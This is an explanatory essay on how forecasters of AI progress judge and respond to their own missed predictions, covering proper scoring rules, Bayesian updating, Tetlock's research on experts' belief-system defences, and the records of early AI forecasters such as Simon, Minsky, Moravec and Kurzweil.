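# How forecasters of AI progress account for their own past misses

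## What counts as a miss, and what counts as learning from it

People have published forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s. Some forecasts give the year in which machines will match humans at most kinds of work. Others give the odds that a program will pass a particular exam, or estimate its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems. The forecasters include AI researchers answering surveys, competitors in forecasting tournaments, and writers with a theory of where the technology is heading. Many of the dates they gave have passed, so their forecasts can be compared with events. Some forecasters expected too much too soon, and others were surprised by how fast AI progressed. How they responded to these errors bears more directly on whether their next forecast deserves trust than the errors themselves do.

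### When a forecast has missed

The simplest forecast gives a date, such as 2035 for machines doing a certain job. The year is usually a median, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then, so arrival in 2033 or 2037 wouldn't make the forecast wrong. To tell whether it missed, a reader needs the spread around the date. If the forecaster put 80% of the probability between 2030 and 2045, the forecast missed if the event happens in 2027 or still hasn't happened by the end of 2045. Someone who expected slow progress learns of the mistake when the event happens, while someone who expected fast progress may have to wait decades for the range to run out.

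A second kind of forecast gives the probability that something will happen by a certain date, such as a 10% chance that an AI system does the job by the end of 2027. Only a forecast of 0% or 100% can be proven wrong outright. Any other forecast is a miss if the forecaster gave the actual outcome a low probability, as when an event happens after a forecast of 10% or doesn't happen after a forecast of 90%. The threshold for "low" is a convention, but no sensible threshold would make it a miss when an event given a 40% chance happens.

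Forecasts of a quantity come with a range, such as an 80% chance that the best score on some benchmark will lie between 40 and 60. A result outside the range is a miss. Forecasters with well-calibrated 80% ranges should miss one time in five, and if they never miss, their ranges are too wide. The size of the error also matters, and in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990) the psychologist Paul Meehl proposed comparing it with the whole span of values that anyone would have considered reasonable. Suppose a quantity that can lie anywhere from −1 to 1 turns out to be 0.4. On Meehl's view, a theory that wrongly predicted a value between 0.1 and 0.3 deserves more attention than one that correctly predicted a value above zero, because its prediction covered only a tenth of the possible range and missed by only a twentieth of it.

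A forecast can be called a miss only if people agree on what happened. Tournament organisers write rules in advance for resolution, the decision on how a question came out, but those rules may not match what the forecaster had in mind. The measurements can also change. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), which began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the data, found that new versions of a benchmark did not always keep the old scale and that testing procedures changed. A forecaster may therefore have predicted one quantity while the testers later measured another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that no forecast of the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the range of human abilities) has resolved yet. AGI forecasters can therefore be judged only on their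 nearer predictions, and the paper adds that a good record on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long and vague ones.

### Calibration and scores

A single bad result is weak evidence about a forecaster. Calibration has to be judged over many forecasts, by checking, for example, whether about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happened. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published an early check in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), grouping 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast was under 20%, and only half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasts did separate wet periods from dry ones, but the high probabilities were far too high.

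Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster can say 30% every morning and be perfectly calibrated without looking at the sky. These forecasts lack what Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call sharpness, meaning how tightly a forecast concentrates on particular outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) raises the same problem for AI systems that make forecasts, and recommends reporting calibration along with at least the Brier and log scores.

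The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. (Brier added the squares for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score; the single square is now common for yes-or-no questions.) Brier worried about forecasters studying the scoring system instead of the weather, and under his formula they gain nothing by it. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q and announces p. They should expect a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The announcement does not affect the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get the best expected score by announcing what they believe. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

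Some plausible-looking scoring rules can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. If the penalty were the absolute difference between probability and outcome, rather than the squared difference, a person who believed 20% would do best to announce zero. Gneiting and Raftery found this problem in practice in 16,015 records of air-pressure forecasts for the Pacific Northwest. The forecasts were overconfident, and four proper scores were all best when they widened the spread by factors between 1.6 and 2.4. An improper score that rewarded the probability density at the observed value was best when they shrank the spread to a twentieth of the original.

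The log score depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms and the sign reversed, it measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. In an invented example, a slow model of AI progress gives an AI system a 2% chance of passing a certain engineering exam by December, and a fast model gives it a 20% chance. The table adds a third, near-certain forecast for comparison.

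| Probability of a pass | Brier score if it passes | Surprise if it passes | Brier score if it fails | Surprise if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 2.3 bits | 0.04 | 0.32 bits |
| 2% | 0.96 | 5.6 bits | 0.0004 | 0.03 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 10.0 bits | 0.000001 | 0.001 bits |

The system passes, so both models score badly, and the slow one scores worse. Forecasts of 2% and 0.1% get almost the same Brier score, because both are close to the maximum penalty of 1. Their log scores differ by more than four bits. The log score has no maximum penalty, so a forecaster who said 0% would receive an infinite one.

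Ranges have a proper score as well. The interval score that Gneiting and Raftery recommend adds the width of the range to a penalty proportional to how far outside it the result fell, so lower scores are better. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten points for each point of distance. A range of 40 to 60 with a result of 70 therefore scores 20 plus 100, or 120. A wider range of 30 to 75 would have scored 45.

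### How far one miss should move a belief

Besides grading forecasts, scores can be used to work out how much anyone who relied on a model should now trust it. Suppose that before the exam Ana was 90% sure that the slow model was right and 10% sure that the fast one was. The chance that the slow model is right and the system passes is 0.9 × 0.02, or 0.018. For the fast model it is 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.020. Since the system passed, Ana's confidence in the slow model should fall to 0.018 out of 0.038, or about 47%. A second independent miss of the same kind would lower it to about 8%.

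The calculation is even easier with odds. Ana began at 9 to 1 in favour of the slow model. The fast model had made the result ten times as likely, so her odds drop to 9 to 10, and a second miss takes them to 9 to 100. This factor of ten matches the gap between 5.6 and 2.3 bits, since each bit is a factor of two. Gneiting and Raftery give the general rule that the difference between two models' log scores is the logarithm of the factor by which the odds between them should shift.

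Her own forecasts should change too. Before the first exam, weighing both models, she should have put the chance of a pass at 3.8%. She should raise that to about 11% for the next comparable exam, and to about 18% after a second miss. If she still says 4%, she has not updated on the evidence, whatever she writes about it.

Yet 47% is a long way from zero. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a 2% chance to each of fifty unrelated events has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of them happen, and critics will remember that one. Results that fit the forecast count as well, but each counts for little. Had the system failed the exam, Ana's confidence in the slow model would have risen only from 90% to 92%, and it takes about eleven such failures to offset one pass. The calculation also assumes that the second miss is independent of the first, which would not be true of two similar exams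 taken by the same AI system. It also covers only the models Ana has thought of. If three such exams in a row end in a pass, the fast model has done badly too, since that run had less than a 1% chance under it, and she should start looking for a third model.

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning of AI catastrophe, disagreed about how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. He also wrote down in advance how a gold would change his views. He would give Yudkowsky one bit of credit, which doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. He would also raise his own probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and take the result as evidence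 that his error bars in general were too narrow.

AI systems reached gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. At the outset, a reader had objected that a doubling was far too much for one question that neither man had thought much about, and suggested an adjustment of about 5%. Christiano largely agreed. He replied that the bet compared a few hours of thinking on each side, while people really wanted to compare two whole pictures of how AI develops. That gap is common. The arithmetic is exact for the models that produced the numbers, but a quick guess may be only loosely connected to the forecaster's worldview.

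### Three responses to a miss

After a miss, a forecaster can offer a special-case explanation, which says what went wrong but changes neither the method nor the next forecast. In the invented case, a defender of the slow model might say that the exam questions had leaked into the AI system's training data. In a number revision, the forecaster uses the same method to produce a new date or probability, for example by rerunning the trend with the new data point and moving the forecast from 2040 to 2034. Ana's move from 4% to 11% is a number revision, because her method had always been to weigh the two models. In a method revision, the forecaster changes the data, the model or the reasoning, for instance after noticing that the slow model left out how fast companies were raising their spending.

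A special-case explanation can be true, so the ways of explaining a miss can't simply be ranked from worst to best. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that nobody ever tests a hypothesis alone. A prediction follows from a theory together with many background assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that something among them is wrong, but not what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. The two explanations looked equally good when astronomers first offered them, but Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein later explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory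 of gravity.

The next prediction separated them. The philosopher Imre Lakatos turned this point into a general test, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*. After a failure, scientists may protect the core of a theory by changing the assumptions around it, provided that the amended version makes new predictions and some of them come true. A programme is degenerating if its followers only explain failures after the event. Meehl added that a theory is worth rescuing this way only if it already has "money in the bank", a record of risky predictions that succeeded. In Ana's calculation, that record belongs in her starting confidence. If she had started with 99% confidence in the slow model, one miss would have lowered it to 91%, and looking for a leak would have been a reasonable first step.

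The same test applies to the leaked-exam explanation. If leaked questions explain the result, the AI system should do much worse on a newly written exam, and the forecaster defending the explanation can put a probability on that before anyone runs the exam. A poor result would vindicate both the explanation and the unchanged forecast. If the system passes again, the explanation fails, and a forecaster who then offers a second one is using what the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a belief-system defence.

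Outsiders cannot see forecasters' reasoning, so they have to classify responses to a miss by what forecasters publish. They need at least a dated forecast from before the miss and another on the same question from after it. If the two match and the forecaster explains the miss, the response was a special-case explanation. If they differ, outsiders also need the method, as code, a formula or at least a written argument, because they can't tell from the new number alone whether the forecaster added a data point or changed the model. If the method isn't public, forecasts on related questions give a partial clue, because someone who has changed how they reason about AI progress should have changed several forecasts at once. A statement like Christiano's is better evidence than any of these because it commits the forecaster to a particular change before the outcome is known. Few forecasters write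 one, so for most of them the best available check is their next forecast.

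## How experts explain failed predictions: the psychological studies

Tetlock became interested in belief-system defences in the 1980s, while watching American political advisers misjudge the Soviet Union. Liberals thought Ronald Reagan was dangerously foolish, and conservatives thought the Soviet system was permanent. When Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and the Soviet Union later collapsed, both camps explained events in ways that let them keep their political views. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) likened this to an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", in which people take any result as confirming what they already thought. To study it, he needed forecasts recorded before the events, and he spent nearly twenty years collecting them.

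Tetlock signed up 284 experts, according to Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't*. Most had doctorates, and on average they had worked in their fields for twelve years. In *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book on the project, Collins says the experts usually divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner put the total at about 28,000 predictions.

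As a group, the experts barely beat a rule that gave each of three possible outcomes an equal chance. They did much better than a comparison group of Berkeley undergraduates, but worse than a simple formula that projected the recent past forward. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that experts who were 90% confident were right about 70% of the time. On some questions, once the outcome was known, he asked the experts how sound their original reading of the situation had been, how confident they still were in it, and what they thought of various explanations for the result.

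### Almost wrong and almost right

Tetlock reported two studies of how experts explain failed predictions in a 1998 paper, *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*. A close-call counterfactual is a claim that history nearly went another way. He measured each expert's need for closure, meaning a preference for quick, simple explanations and a reluctance to reconsider them.

In the first study, which concerned the past, Tetlock asked specialists in history and international affairs how far they accepted certain general theories. One was neorealist balancing, which holds that when one state threatens to become too powerful, others combine to stop it, and which implies that Hitler was bound to lose. Tetlock then presented stories in which the theory nearly failed, for example that Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Hermann Göring had kept bombing British airbases and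 radar stations. An expert could object that Göring could not have done this, that Germany would not have won even if he had, or that a German victory would have changed little in the long run. Experts committed to a theory used all three objections more than others did. They used the third objection most and the first least.

This alone is weak evidence of bias. Someone who has studied the war and concluded that Germany could not have won will reject the story, and may be right. But the experts with a high need for closure, meaning a preference for firm answers, were the most likely to reject such stories, and that preference has no bearing on whether Germany could have won.

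In the second study, Tetlock used forecasts whose deadlines had passed, including some from the late 1980s about the Soviet Communist Party and white minority rule in South Africa. He asked the experts to rate, on a nine-point scale, how sound their original reading of the situation had been. Depending on the topic, the average rating was between 6.5 and 7.6 among experts who had been right and between 6.3 and 7.1 among those who had been wrong.

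Many of the experts who had been wrong said they had nearly been right. Those who had predicted a more authoritarian Soviet regime pointed to the hardliners' coup of August 1991, which they thought had almost succeeded. Those who had expected minority rule to last in South Africa said it could easily have done so without two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. Experts with a high need for closure were again the most likely to make this argument.

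The two findings are harder to excuse together than separately, because experts with the same trait tended to see history as hard to change where a theory had succeeded and easy to change where it had failed. For example, an expert who believes that individuals rarely change the course of events should be reluctant to blame a failed forecast on Mandela.

In a 1999 paper, Tetlock compared how strongly experts defended their failed forecasts with how much they changed their minds. The more confident experts had been in a forecast, the more they defended it after it failed. Those who defended it strongly tended to keep their confidence, while those who offered little defence tended to lower theirs. This doesn't establish which came first, because some experts may have already decided not to change their minds and then looked for reasons.

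### The seven defences

LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's 2005 book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, lists seven defences that the experts used. The first four examples in the table follow Tetlock's own, and the last three are invented.

| Defence | Example |
|---|---|
| The forecast never had a fair test | Shock therapy would have prevented hyperinflation, but the government never really tried it |
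| An outside shock intervened | Privatisation would have brought growth if the government hadn't unexpectedly loosened monetary policy |
| It nearly happened | The Moscow coup of 1991 almost succeeded |
| Right, but early | The European Union hasn't fallen apart yet, but it will |
| Politics is unpredictable | Nobody could have foreseen that election, so missing it is no mark against the theory |
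| It was the right mistake | Overrating the Soviet threat was safer than underrating it |
| Bad luck | The forecast gave peace an 85% chance, and the other 15% came up |

Several of these explanations should change the expert's next forecast if the expert believes them. Someone who decides that politics is hopelessly unpredictable should stop giving 90% probabilities. Collins notes that forecasters who began by thinking they were good at forecasting sounded like radical sceptics by the end. Anyone who says "right, but early" should give a new date, and someone who has learned how easily a shock can upset a forecast should allow more for shocks next time.

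Experts who use the "right mistake" defence confuse how likely an event is with whether to prepare for it. A government may be wise to prepare for an attack that has a 10% chance of happening, because being unprepared could do so much harm. But the analyst should still put the chance at 10%. An analyst who says 60% to make sure that ministers act has given a wrong forecast, even if the ministers should prepare.

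Tetlock told WNYC Studios that experts with one big idea usually belong to a political or theoretical movement, whose members help them come up with excuses when their predictions fail.

### Reputational bets

A list of excuses doesn't show that anyone should have changed their mind. In the fourth chapter of the book, Tetlock described a test that judged experts against their own earlier answers. Before the event, they said how confident they were in their own view of the situation, how likely an outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. These answers are enough to calculate, using Bayes' rule, how confident they should be afterwards. Tetlock called these forecasts reputational bets, because experts who give an outcome very different odds from their rivals are staking their reputation on it. Once the outcome was known, he asked again how confident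 they were and compared the actual change with the calculated one.

He then compared two kinds of thinker, using labels from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and try to extend it to everything. Foxes know many small things, distrust grand theories and piece together ideas that may conflict. The difference is one of degree and concerns how people think more than what they believe, so there were hedgehogs of every ideology.

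LeCompte gives the results for both groups as shares of the revision that Bayes' rule required:

| | After a wrong forecast | After a right forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Foxes | 59% | 60% |
| Hedgehogs | 19% | 80% |

In the earlier example, Ana's confidence in the slow model should have fallen from 90% to 47% after one miss. A typical fox in her position would have lowered it only to about 65%, and a typical hedgehog only to about 82%. In some of Tetlock's exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

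Because hedgehogs update more after hits than after misses, their beliefs become more distorted over time than they would if they simply updated slowly. Suppose an expert begins at 50% between two views, and under each view its favoured outcome has an 80% chance and the rival's has a 20% chance. One hit and one miss should cancel out and leave the expert at 50%. A fox who updates at the rates in the table ends at about 48%. A hedgehog rises to 74% after the hit and falls only to 68% after the miss. After another hit and another miss, the hedgehog is at 80%, despite having been right only half the time.

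The shortfalls could also mean that the original bets were exaggerated. LeCompte reports that experts generally gave probabilities as though their own view were certainly right. If they overstated how strongly an outcome would favour one view over the other, the revision calculated from Bayes' rule was too large, and it was sensible to revise by less. A reader raised a similar objection to the size of the update Christiano had promised on the Olympiad question. Exaggerated bets could explain why the foxes fell equally short after hits and misses. They are a poor explanation for the hedgehogs, who should then have fallen short after their successes too.

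Foxes were also the better forecasters, both in calibration and in telling likely events from unlikely ones, but their open-mindedness could also mislead them. In one exercise, Tetlock asked experts whether Quebec would leave Canada, and their probabilities added up to 100%. When he split the possibilities into detailed scenarios with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions, the probabilities added up to 158% on average and 209% among the foxes. Even after the foxes trimmed their numbers back to 100%, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. Someone who finds every story plausible can be swayed too easily, which is a risk for anyone who updates on each new argument about AI.

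According to Collins, the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs and about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, because the hedgehogs' extreme errors partly cancelled out. So an accurate group average is weak evidence that any member of the group learns from a miss.

All these figures come from political experts of the 1980s and 1990s. Many probably answered off the top of their heads, as Collins points out, and they had little at stake. It would be a mistake to assume that an AI researcher with one big idea also makes 19% of the required revision. Tetlock's experts tended to overestimate the probability of change, hedgehogs more than foxes, whereas AI forecasters have erred in both directions. AI forecasters can also check some excuses by testing a system again, which is impossible with an event like the Moscow coup. The reputational-bets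 test would be easy to repeat with AI forecasters, since it takes three numbers from each of them before a result and one afterwards.

### Misremembered forecasts

Tetlock could run that test only because he had the earlier answers in writing. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was and to misremember what they predicted, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

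Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth demonstrated hindsight bias in an experiment published in 1975 as *I Knew It Would Happen*. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students in Israel to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. After the trips, they asked the same students to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had for events they believed had happened, and lower ones for events they believed had not.

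Menand reports in *EVERYBODY’S AN EXPERT*, his *New Yorker* review of Tetlock's book, that after an event had happened, Tetlock's experts routinely misremembered the probability they had given it. Hedgehogs did this more than foxes. The experts also remembered other people's forecasts as less accurate than they had been.

These memory errors can hide a miss before anyone has to explain it. Suppose a forecaster gave an event a 10% chance, a rival gave it 60%, and it happened. The odds between their two views should shift sixfold in the rival's favour. If the forecaster remembers saying 30%, the shift is only twofold. If the forecaster also remembers the rival saying 30%, the event seems to favour neither view. The forecaster may apply Bayes' rule correctly to these remembered numbers and still reach the wrong answer, without feeling any need to defend the original forecast.

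One hedgehog suggested to Tetlock that hindsight bias might be useful because it clears the mind of possibilities that no longer matter. That may be true for someone who only needs to know how things stand now, but hindsight bias doesn't help forecasters judge how good their forecasts are. Tetlock found that asking experts to reconsider how events might have gone moved their memories part of the way back to their original forecasts. A forecaster who kept a dated note of the original number can recover it exactly.

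### When a defence is sound

Tetlock accepted that any of these defences might be true in a particular case. There was a coup attempt in Moscow in 1991, and a historian could reasonably believe that it nearly succeeded. Unlikely events do happen, and a forecaster who rebuilt a theory after each one would be fitting it to chance events.

A forecast can also be reasonable but wrong. The political scientist Robert Jervis concluded this about the American intelligence agencies' judgement, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Tetlock and Gardner discuss his verdict in a passage of *Superforecasting* quoted in Bet On It's *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch*. Jervis did not excuse the agencies, because he also found errors that they could have corrected. Correcting those errors would mainly have made the agencies less certain. Forecasters can therefore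 be right that their conclusion was reasonable and still have been too confident in it, which they will not discover if they stop at "anyone would have thought so".

Tetlock (2015) also defended hedgehogs in *Edge Master Class 2015*, saying that explaining many facts with few principles is a core scientific value, and that foxes take their best ideas from hedgehogs and would probably forecast worse without them. He told WNYC Studios that hedgehogs would be over-represented among the experts with the most far-sighted predictions of the past fifty years, though they are less accurate on average. A field may therefore gain from having a few people who stick with a theory through bad results. That is a good reason to keep working on the theory, but it doesn't justify telling the public that its predictions are 90% likely to come true.

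A theory's past successes don't excuse the hedgehogs' small revisions either, because the experts' starting confidence already reflected those successes. The hedgehogs made only 19% of the change that their starting confidence required. Small revisions would be easier to excuse if the expert had learned something new, for instance that the government had never carried out the policy on which the forecast depended. The result would then be weak evidence about the theory, and the expert would be right to remain as confident in it as before.

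To test whether sound excuses of this kind explained why the hedgehogs did worse than the foxes, Tetlock adjusted the scores for the difficulty of the questions, disputes about what had happened, mistakes on the safe side and near misses. According to LeCompte, credit for near misses helped the hedgehogs, who had more misses to excuse, but they caught up with the foxes only when Tetlock made the credit implausibly large.

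Many experts asked for leniency because their own failed predictions had nearly come true, but almost none extended it to other people whose predictions had failed. An honest defence has to apply to rivals' failures and to the expert's own successes. If a failed coup is a partial excuse for those who predicted a hardline Soviet Union, it should also count partly against those who predicted reform, since they were nearly wrong.

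A defence also needs evidence other than the miss itself. Slate Star Codex (2016) quotes the Roman physician Galen, who wrote that everyone who drank a certain remedy recovered, except those it did not help, who died. He concluded that it "fails only in incurable cases". Galen identified incurable patients only by their deaths, so no death could count against the remedy. He could have made the claim testable by naming the incurable patients before he treated them. "The government never really tried it" has the same flaw unless the expert says in advance what trying it would involve, or accepts someone else's judgement of whether the government did.

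Bad luck is the easiest defence to check, if the forecaster has kept a record. One failure after a forecast of 85% is unremarkable. But if 40 out of 100 such forecasts fail, and the events were unrelated, luck is no longer a believable explanation, and the forecaster should give a probability closer to 60% the next time they are inclined to say 85%.

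## Predictions from the first fifty years of AI

Early AI forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. But many named a year that has since passed, and several lived long enough to comment on the results.

### Chess champion by 1967

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He and Allen Newell had helped write the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in logic and is often called the first AI program. In the printed version of the speech, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them. Nearly 37 years after the speech, in *Herbert A. Simon*, an interview for *Omni* magazine, Stewart (1994) asked Simon how the predictions had turned out.

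| Prediction for 1967 | Simon's verdict in 1994 |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Wrong "by a factor of four" |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | Right: a computer proved a significant theorem |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Right: professional musicians found such music aesthetically interesting |
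| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Right, apart from a quibble over "most" |

Simon marked himself generously on the last three. His 1957 prediction required the computer to discover the theorem as well as prove it, and the theorem had to be new. In 1994 he mentioned neither condition and didn't say which theorem he meant. The best-known early example is the four-colour theorem, which a computer helped prove in 1976, but people had conjectured it more than a century earlier. For the music, he had played recordings to several musicians without telling them what they were hearing, but his standard was "interesting", which is lower than the "considerable aesthetic value" he had predicted. Computer music had already met that lower standard when he made the prediction, since the 1957 speech mentioned a computer at the University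 of Illinois whose music a competent judge found aesthetically interesting.

On chess, Simon admitted the error and told Stewart that the job would take 40 years instead of ten. Forty years from 1957 was 1997, and in May of that year IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997) discuss the result in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*. Simon's revised forecast was accurate, but it was easier to make than the original because he was looking three years ahead instead of ten, and the best programs already examined 50 million positions before each move.

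Simon also offered what he called an alibi, which was that he had expected a huge increase in effort on computer chess that never came. This explained only the chess miss. He could have concluded that he overestimated how hard other people would work on problems that excited him, and revised his method, but he did not. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an email exchange between Rapaport and Simon, Simon called the four predictions highly successful, said he would make them again for the same reasons, and joked that some people never seem to learn.

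This defense also leaves out how the computer won. Simon had expected programs to play as people do, using rules of thumb to pick a few promising moves. In the obituary *Herbert A. Simon*, Gobet recalls that Deep Blue's victory pleased Simon but that its reliance on brute force disappointed him. In print, Simon and his co-author Toshinori Munakata gave more credit to chess knowledge. Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov in 1996, and its speed had only doubled by the time it won. Looking one move further ahead multiplied the number of positions by four or five, so doubling the speed let it look at most half a move deeper. They concluded that better knowledge of chess must explain most of the improvement. Their argument is a good one for that year's improvement, but it doesn't explain how much of the machine's overall strength came from examining 200 million positions a second.

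In recollections quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, the chess programmer Hans Berliner says he laughed at Simon's prediction in the 1950s because the program behind it had never played a tournament game and had serious weaknesses. When he later raised this with Simon, Simon replied that such predictions spur a field towards important goals. This resembles the "right mistake" defence that Tetlock heard from political experts, since a bold date can attract good researchers even if it isn't the most likely one.

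Simon heard objections long before the deadline. In 1958 the mathematician Richard Bellman, in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, sarcastically advised would-be prophets to follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. The advice had a serious side, because a prediction that something won't happen can be proved wrong at any moment, while someone who predicts that it will happen can always ask for more time.

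The chess player David Levy ignored Bellman's advice. According to Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, Levy speculated around 1973 that no program would earn the title of International Master before 2000, and that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book". By 1979, after a hard-fought win against a computer, he had reversed his forecast and was sure that a machine would become champion in due course. This was 18 years before Deep Blue's victory, but his new forecast had no date, so it could not be proved wrong.

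### Simon, Minsky and human-level machines

Simon's most quoted forecast dates from 1960, though people often cite it from a book he published in 1965. He wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that the quotation sounds more extreme out of context. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Comparative advantage means that a worker can be worse than a machine at everything and still be worth employing where the gap is smallest.

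The context shows that Simon wasn't forecasting the end of human employment, but his technical claim was still wrong, because no machine of 1980 or 1985 could do the work of a plumber or a lawyer. When Stewart asked him in 1994 about limits to machine intelligence, Simon said he knew of none that didn't also apply to people, and that experiments would settle the matter in the long run. He gave no new date, so there is no second forecast to compare with the first.

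Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, is famous for an even bolder prediction, which he may never have made. In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that a robot could explore the moon by itself for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

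Minsky undoubtedly wrote, in a 1967 book, that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, the deadline passed in the 1990s and the prediction was wrong. In an interview published in 1997, he recalled that around 1970 he had believed only that an intelligent system would take between four and 400 years, a line he credited to John McCarthy, another founder of the field. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky using the line before 1981. Minsky may have changed his mind between 1967 and 1970, or he may have misremembered his forecast, as Fischhoff and Beyth's students did theirs.

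McCarthy seems to have changed his reasoning as well as his date. Hans Moravec, who later worked at McCarthy's Stanford laboratory, says McCarthy founded it in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take between five and 500 years, a forecast that would be wrong only if AI arrived before 1982 or after 2477. If Moravec is right about the original goal, the change was a method revision, because McCarthy had stopped treating AI as a decade's work and now thought it depended on discoveries whose timing nobody could predict.

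The British mathematician I. J. Good mostly revised his dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for a machine that could redesign itself and set off an explosion of scientific progress. By 1970 he expected a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity in 1994, give or take ten years. He made these revisions before his earlier dates had passed, but the last range ended in 2004 without such a machine.

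### Moravec's arithmetic and Kurzweil's marks

Moravec based his dates on computing power. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that matching the human brain would take about ten trillion calculations a second. He projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In *Robot* (1999), he expected robots with human-level intelligence by 2040.

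Moravec's date for affordable machines slipped by ten years, from 2030 in his 1988 forecast to 2040. People sometimes describe the slip as thirty years, counting from 2010, but that date was for a supercomputer. Moravec had also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, or a little over three doublings. If computing power doubled every 18 months, this number revision would account for about five years of the slip. He also described stages through which robots would pass, with abilities like those of a lizard, then a mouse, a monkey and finally a person. Allowing time for each stage was a method revision, and he made it before his 2010 deadline.

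He revised the right part of his forecast. By 2010 the fastest supercomputers had exceeded his original target about a hundredfold, but they were nowhere near human intelligence. He was right about the hardware but wrong to assume that intelligence would soon follow. Several later models of AI progress also start from the computing power of the brain, so they face the same difficulty.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also extrapolated trends in computing. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) lists many predictions for 2009 and 2019, and in 2010 he graded 147 of those for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He counted the first two groups as correct, for an accuracy of 86%.

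Outsiders rated Kurzweil's predictions much lower. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) used his book as one of five case studies. Stuart Armstrong divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them. About 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". When he repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019 and a larger group, more than half of the verdicts were "false".

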